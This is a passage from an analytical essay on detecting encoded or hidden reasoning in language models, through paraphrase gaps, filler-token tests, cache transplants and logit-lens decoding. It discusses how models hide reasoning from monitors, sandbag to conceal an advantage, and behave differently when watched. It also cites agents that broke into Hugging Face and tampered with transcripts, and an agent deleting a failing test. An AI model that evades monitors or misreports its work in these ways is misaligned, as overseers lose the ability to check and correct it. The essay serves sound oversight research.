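Suppose both models score 40% without the text. With the text, the Receiver reaches 90% and the Sentinel 60%. Their gains are 50 and 20 points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing this gap by the Receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.6, the share of the useful content that the Sentinel cannot use. The definition builds on Xu and colleagues' work on usable information, but uses accuracy or another measure of success instead of log-probabilities.

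The measure behaved as intended on models trained to follow a series of coin flips in code words. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel could interpret none of the code, 0.29 when it could interpret part of it, and about zero when the same model filled both roles. An ordinary Sentinel worked out the code more often when given more tokens to reason about the text, which also reduced the gap.

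Anwar and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters as a paraphraser, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it when the Receiver's answer changed. The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap. It greatly increased what the Sentinel could get from the text, while the Receiver could still use as much as before. In effect, it had learned to translate the code into language that the Sentinel can use. A comparison paraphraser, rewarded for the task and for preserving the answer but not for a small gap, did not achieve this. A translation is much more useful to an overseer than a deletion, but this was a toy task, and the experimenters had put the code there themselves.

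One weakness of the gap is that it depends on the question the two models have to answer. In one test, the gap on the same partly encoded text was almost zero when the models had to predict the answer to a problem, but large when they had to spot remarks about being evaluated. Someone who asked only the first question would have missed the remarks. Another weakness is that a Receiver could do badly on purpose to hide its advantage.

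The gap is too large when the Sentinel does badly for unrelated reasons. In the loan experiments, the gap was between 27 and 52 points for all six encodings that Anwar and colleagues planted. But in the case with the 52-point gap, the Sentinel scored only 48%, apparently because the style of the summaries was unfamiliar. It scored 65% when it first rewrote each summary in its own style, which would shrink the gap to about 35 points.

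A text can also help the Receiver simply by giving it more positions to calculate at. In *Reading Between the Dots*, meaningless filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the letter task by 9 points and a large Qwen model's by 4. With DeepSeek as the Receiver and Qwen as the Sentinel, the gap for filler would be 5 points and the normalised gap 0.56, although filler contains nothing to decode. An auditor should therefore also measure how much each model gains from filler of the same length as the text, since only a gap larger than the filler's points to something in the wording.

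### How well models can reason in code

Paraphrase tests are most informative if models can use encoded reasoning. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) first tested whether models can hide a known number sequence in an ordinary-looking answer. The main test gave 34 models sequences of one-, two- and three-digit numbers. The highest rate of exact reproduction was 54%, which Claude Opus 4.5 reached on sequences with four digits in total. No model exactly reproduced a sequence of 16 or more digits. Sequences made up only of single-digit numbers were much easier, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced all of those with eight numbers.

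Encoded reasoning is harder because the model also has to work out what to hide. Karpov tested five models on arithmetic, equations and mazes, choosing problems that each model could solve with written reasoning but not by answering directly. The model had to hide its encoded reasoning about the problem inside its answer to an unrelated question. In a comparison run, it wrote 400 dots before answering. The table counts the problems on which only one of the two methods worked. An encoded attempt counted as a success only if a monitor didn't detect it.

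| Model | Only coded reasoning worked | Only the dots worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

No model did better with the code than with dots, although the difference for GPT-5.4-mini could easily be chance. For these models, meaningless filler supported unwritten reasoning at least as well as a code did, and rewording has no effect on filler. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is surprisingly high. It was given 50 problems from each of three task families, all selected because it had failed to answer them directly, and it seems to have solved most of them with dots. Filler helped far less in *Reading Between the Dots*. Before attributing the result to the cache, one would want to confirm that the model wrote only dots.

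Low scores for the code also reflect more than ability, since some models refused and others ignored the instruction and reasoned openly. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, dealt with this partly by training models for the task. They separate three abilities: hiding a message that the prompt supplies, reasoning in an openly unreadable format, and reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. The third is the main concern for a paraphrase test.

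They tested frontier models on a version of the shell game, with a ball under one of five cups. A transformer can add up many numbers in parallel without writing anything down. But if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a fixed number of layers can track the ball this way for only a limited number of moves, so success on a long enough sequence would have to involve the written text. No model scored higher with concealed reasoning than with no reasoning, and only GPT-5.5 gained from openly unreadable reasoning.

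Models hid the first few intermediate results correctly, but their accuracy on later ones fell to chance. Schulz and colleagues think that the models worked out the first steps internally and wrote them down in code, without reading them back to compute the next step. If so, even the correct part of the code was a by-product of hidden computation, and rewording it would not have made the model less accurate.

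Reinforcement learning gave similar results. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned to reason in an unreadable format almost immediately and to hide given messages within about a hundred training steps. When it had to conceal its reasoning, it still got only 69% of intermediate values right after 760 steps, where guessing gives 50%. Training directly on correct examples taught concealed reasoning for some combinations of model and task, but took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as learning to hide messages did.

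The one clear exception was a cover task that made hiding information especially convenient. On this task, GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the hidden problems after seeing only instructions and examples, compared with 46% without reasoning, and the Qwen model learned to encode every intermediate value within about twenty steps. A larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, learned to do the same, using a code described in its prompt, even when the reward depended only on its final answer.

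## What a monitor built on these tests would need

In the cache experiments, researchers chose the task in advance and usually knew which hidden result to look for. People who oversee a model in use rarely have either advantage. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards.

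An audit can use every test described so far. The auditor picks the tasks and runs hundreds of variations to test whether the model can use a hidden channel. A live monitor has a single conversation that nobody designed as a test. It has to determine whether a particular answer or action depends on something unwritten, and do so before the action takes effect.

Investigators have more time, and because the text fixes the cache, anyone with the weights and the complete transcript can rebuild every cache entry months later and intervene on it as often as they like. But investigators may not have both the weights and a complete transcript. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI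 told them its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had also tampered with parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. Re-encoding an altered passage gives the cache of the altered text, which may differ from the cache the agent used.

### Access, comparisons and computation

| Test | Access | Comparison | Extra computation | Main obstacle in a live conversation |
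|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encode a passage without its context, or with another model | Weights and cache | The original cache of the same words | One more reading of the passage | Removing context also removes legitimate meaning |
| Block entries | Weights and control of attention | The unblocked run and a control block | Reprocessing everything after the block | Nobody knows which entries to block, and the model may compensate |
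| Transplant entries | Weights and cache | A donor with the same tokens at the same positions, and a known answer for each run | Two readings per pair | There is no donor and often no single correct answer |
| Edit entries | Weights and cache | The unedited run | One more reading per edit | The experimenter supplies the state instead of finding one |
| Paraphrase and regenerate | The full reasoning text, and a way to make the model continue from a changed version | The original continuation | A paraphraser and a new continuation | The model can restart a hidden calculation |

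Outsiders studying closed models can't access the weights or cache, and often can't see the full reasoning text. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what AI companies documented in May 2026. OpenAI returned summaries of its models' reasoning and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the tokens themselves. Anthropic's interface could return the text or a summary, though it omitted the reasoning by default for some models. A customer who sees only a summary can't run a paraphrase test. Anyone can still add dots to a question and see whether accuracy rises, as Greenblatt did with Gemini and Claude, but that doesn't show what information the dots carry.

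The companies themselves have the access. Even so, *astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 commentary on the safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reports that OpenAI was investing more in other techniques that look inside the model but was not yet using them.

### Building a donor for an agent

Even with full access, a monitor would need a suitable donor, a second run that supplies the replacement cache entries. Suppose an agent has spent 5,000 tokens repairing a program and then deletes a test that keeps failing. Its overseers suspect it decided early on that the task was only an exercise. A second run with different instructions would produce different text after a few words, so its cache entries would not line up with the agent's.

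The overseers could instead swap one fact in the instructions, such as the server's name, for another with the same number of tokens, and then feed the model the same 5,000 tokens. They would transplant the cache entries for those 5,000 tokens and measure how much the log-probability of the deletion command changes. This requires no known correct answer, because the score concerns the action the agent took.

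Someone still has to guess which fact matters. The text may also fit the changed instructions badly, and the donor's cache could then reflect the mismatch as well as the fact. If the agent mentioned the server anywhere in those 5,000 tokens, the transplant would no longer isolate a hidden channel.

Searching for a hidden channel without a guess about where it is takes a lot of compute. To test a 100,000-token transcript in passages of 100 tokens, an overseer has to block each of the 1,000 passages separately and reprocess everything after it. That means processing about 50 million tokens, or 500 times the length of the transcript, and any controls would add to that.

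### How many pairs a negative result needs

Suppose a real channel makes the recipient give the donor's answer in a share $p$ of independent pairs. The chance of seeing at least one such swap in $n$ pairs is $1-(1-p)^n$, so a 95% chance requires

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At the 13% swap rate for DeepSeek's hundred dots, the formula gives 21.5, which rounds up to 22 pairs. An experimenter with ten pairs would see no swap about a quarter of the time, and one with five pairs about half the time. Zero swaps in ten pairs is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

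The other transplants in *Reading Between the Dots* need more pairs. The last column uses the lower end of each 95% confidence interval, which is safer for planning.

| Transplant of all the filler entries | Swap rate (95% interval) | Pairs needed | Pairs needed at the lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled number | 13% (11–16%) | 22 | 26 |
| First of two recalled numbers | 7.4% (4.9–10.1%) | 39 | 60 |
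| Chain of equations | 6.4% (4.2–8.8%) | 46 | 70 |
| Second of two recalled numbers | 2.8% (1.4–4.4%) | 106 | 213 |

One swap is weak evidence if unrelated donors sometimes produce the same answer. If they do so in 1% of pairs, the chance of at least one accidental swap in 22 pairs is about 20%. Requiring at least two swaps in 35 pairs lowers the chance of a false alarm to just under 5%, and the test will still detect a channel with a 13% swap rate 95% of the time. That is adequate for an audit, but a monitor that applied the same rule to 1,000 harmless conversations would raise about 48 false alarms.

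The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. The 500 pairs in the first task drew on at most 314 facts, so each fact appeared in at least three pairs on average. The data therefore contain less information than 500 independent pairs would. Passages from one agent's transcript overlap far more, because they share a prompt, a goal and much of the cache.

An average over many questions cannot identify which answers used the channel. A swap rate of 13% could mean that every question has a 13% chance of swapping with any given donor, in which case trying 22 donors on one conversation would probably reveal the channel. It could also mean that 13% of questions always swap and the rest never do, in which case 22 donors would reveal no more than one. A live monitor would need to know which is true, and the published rates don't distinguish between them. The monitor would also have to process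 each donor at full length, so 35 donors would take about 35 times as much compute as reading the conversation once, plus the compute for generating the continuations.

### Reading what the dots contain

A transplant shows that an answer depends on stored entries, but not what those entries mean. If swapping the coding agent's entries makes the deletion less likely, the original entries may have held the judgement that the task is an exercise, or just a note that this server keeps backups. Dependence alone is also no reason for alarm. When Qwen2.5-7B is given a city and names the capital of its country, it relies on the country without writing it down. A monitor that reported every such dependence would be useless.

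*Reading Between the Dots* therefore also tries to read the content directly. Its decoding method uses no correct answers and trains nothing:

1. Run the model on each question and save the residual stream at every layer and every filler position. In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, that is about 7,000 numbers per layer and position.
2. Convert each saved vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, using the model's own output step. This is called the logit lens. Use only the upper half of the layers, where the readings are more reliable. At each layer and position, subtract the average over many questions, which removes tokens that are always prominent, and keep the 30 highest scores.
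3. Add up each token's scores across all the layers and positions, and keep the top 50 tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

One such list starts with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "Np" further down. This points to boron and neptunium, whose atomic numbers are 5 and 93. Without a judge, the experimenters checked whether the hidden value was among the top two numbers or, for names, among the top two words.

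| Task and model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled number, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two recalled numbers, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two recalled numbers, Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Name of a city or element, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Name of a city or element, Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Middle value in a chain of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

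With the better judge, recovery was 82% to 94%, compared with 35% to 85% without one. These rates cover only questions that the model answered correctly. DeepSeek answered about a quarter of the questions with two recalled numbers correctly.

To check whether the judge was guessing from the type of task, the experimenters gave it the list from a different question, and it recovered the right value in about 1% of cases. In another control, they removed everything except numbers, and Sonnet's success rate with DeepSeek's two numbers fell from 82% to 36%, almost exactly the rate without a judge. So the judge had relied heavily on words such as element names.

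A further control kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. Success fell to 39% for DeepSeek and 28% for Kimi. *Reading Between the Dots* concludes that the judge selects answers from the list and does not generate them. That seems too strong, since the judge still named both numbers in 39% of DeepSeek cases without having them in the list. It probably recalled the atomic numbers from the element names. Such answers still rely on information from the hidden states, but a judge that fills gaps from general knowledge may fill them wrongly when it has less information.

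The equations contain no such clues because their variable names are nonsense, and the judge added nothing for them. Recovery was still high, which is better evidence that the method reads computed values and not just associations with words in the question.

### Why the decoder is not yet a monitor

The logit lens shows only what the output vocabulary can express, so it misses anything stored in directions that don't correspond to tokens, as well as computation done through where the model attends. The method was tested only on values that have a name, in models that had no incentive to hide them. *Reading Between the Dots* suggests that a capable judge might infer a goal or an intent to deceive from related tokens, but it doesn't test this, or whether the method can detect computation that a model has learned to disguise as ordinary token activity.

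The decoder has some help that is easy to overlook. The subtraction in the second step needs many questions in the same format, which a live conversation doesn't provide. The experimenters also knew which positions were filler. The judge's instructions, described as neutral, mention a calculation and specify "two numbers" when there are two to find.

A more serious problem for a monitor is that every tested question had a hidden value to find. The judge may decline to answer, but the experiments don't measure how often it would report a hidden value in text that has none. Without that false alarm rate, nobody can tell how many conversations a monitor would flag needlessly. A readable value may also play no part in the model's answer, as with the country at the last token of Qwen2.5-7B's prompt.

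Decoding hidden states takes less extra compute than transplants, since the model computes the states anyway. In DeepSeek V3, each hidden state has 7,168 numbers and the vocabulary has about 129,000 tokens, so decoding 31 layers takes around 29 billion multiplications per position. Generating a token uses about 37 billion parameters, which takes roughly 37 billion multiplications. Decoding every position would therefore add somewhat less compute than generating the text took, and decoding every tenth position would add less than a tenth of that.

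A monitor that saved everything would need a lot of storage. One position takes about 0.9 megabytes across all layers, so a transcript of 100,000 tokens would take 87 gigabytes. The experiments produced about a terabyte from short questions. A monitor could instead decode each position as it comes and store only the top tokens.

### Reasoning without visible text in late 2026

The usual monitor today is another language model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI's pre-release tests of new models show that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

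One of these properties is how much a model has to write to solve a problem. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity improves a model's ability to reason without a written chain of thought, as do some changes to the architecture. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text, and developers try to lower it in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. The paper predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad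 for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the correlation and asks all the leading companies to publish their own evidence.

If that is right, the trend will be hard to avoid, because it comes from the same improvement that makes models more useful. But these results do not measure hidden channels between positions, since a model that answers immediately may do all the work at a single position. Transplants between matched problems could help show whether the model uses such channels, though only the developers can run them on closed models.

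The results also show what models can do without written reasoning, not how often they omit it when they are free to write. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour needs long reasoning. The limit on opaque serial depth partly supports this view for ordinary transformers, since a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text.

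### How far internal access closes the gap

*Reading Between the Dots* argues that pessimism about monitoring is incomplete, because developers can read part of what the text leaves out. Its evidence is fairly strong on its own tasks, because the transplants point to the same positions as the decoder. Henry argues more broadly for reading internals, because a model that behaves differently when watched can defeat a test of its behaviour but doesn't obviously defeat someone who reads what it computes. That advantage could shrink if developers trained models against the reader, since training might favour whatever the reader misses.

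Henry also quotes the main counterargument, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those that involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. Of these, the filler experiments involved only large models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Unlike an atomic number, which is a single token with a known correct value, a strategy may have no single token that names it. It may also develop over thousands of positions that contain ordinary work as well.

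For now, the sceptics have the stronger case about deployed agents, but the evidence already justifies using these methods in audits. An auditor can choose tasks whose results can be named, build the matched pairs and measure false alarms. A developer could also combine the methods in deployment, running a decoder that needs little compute on live conversations and saving the more compute-intensive transplants for the few it flags.

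An experiment to test whether that would work still looks feasible. The experimenters would give an agent long tasks, half of them containing a fact that changes a later action but that the agent never writes down. The people running the decoder would not know which tasks contained such a fact or what it was. They would have to report how many of the facts they found at a fixed false-alarm rate, then use transplants to check that the agent's action depended on what they had read.
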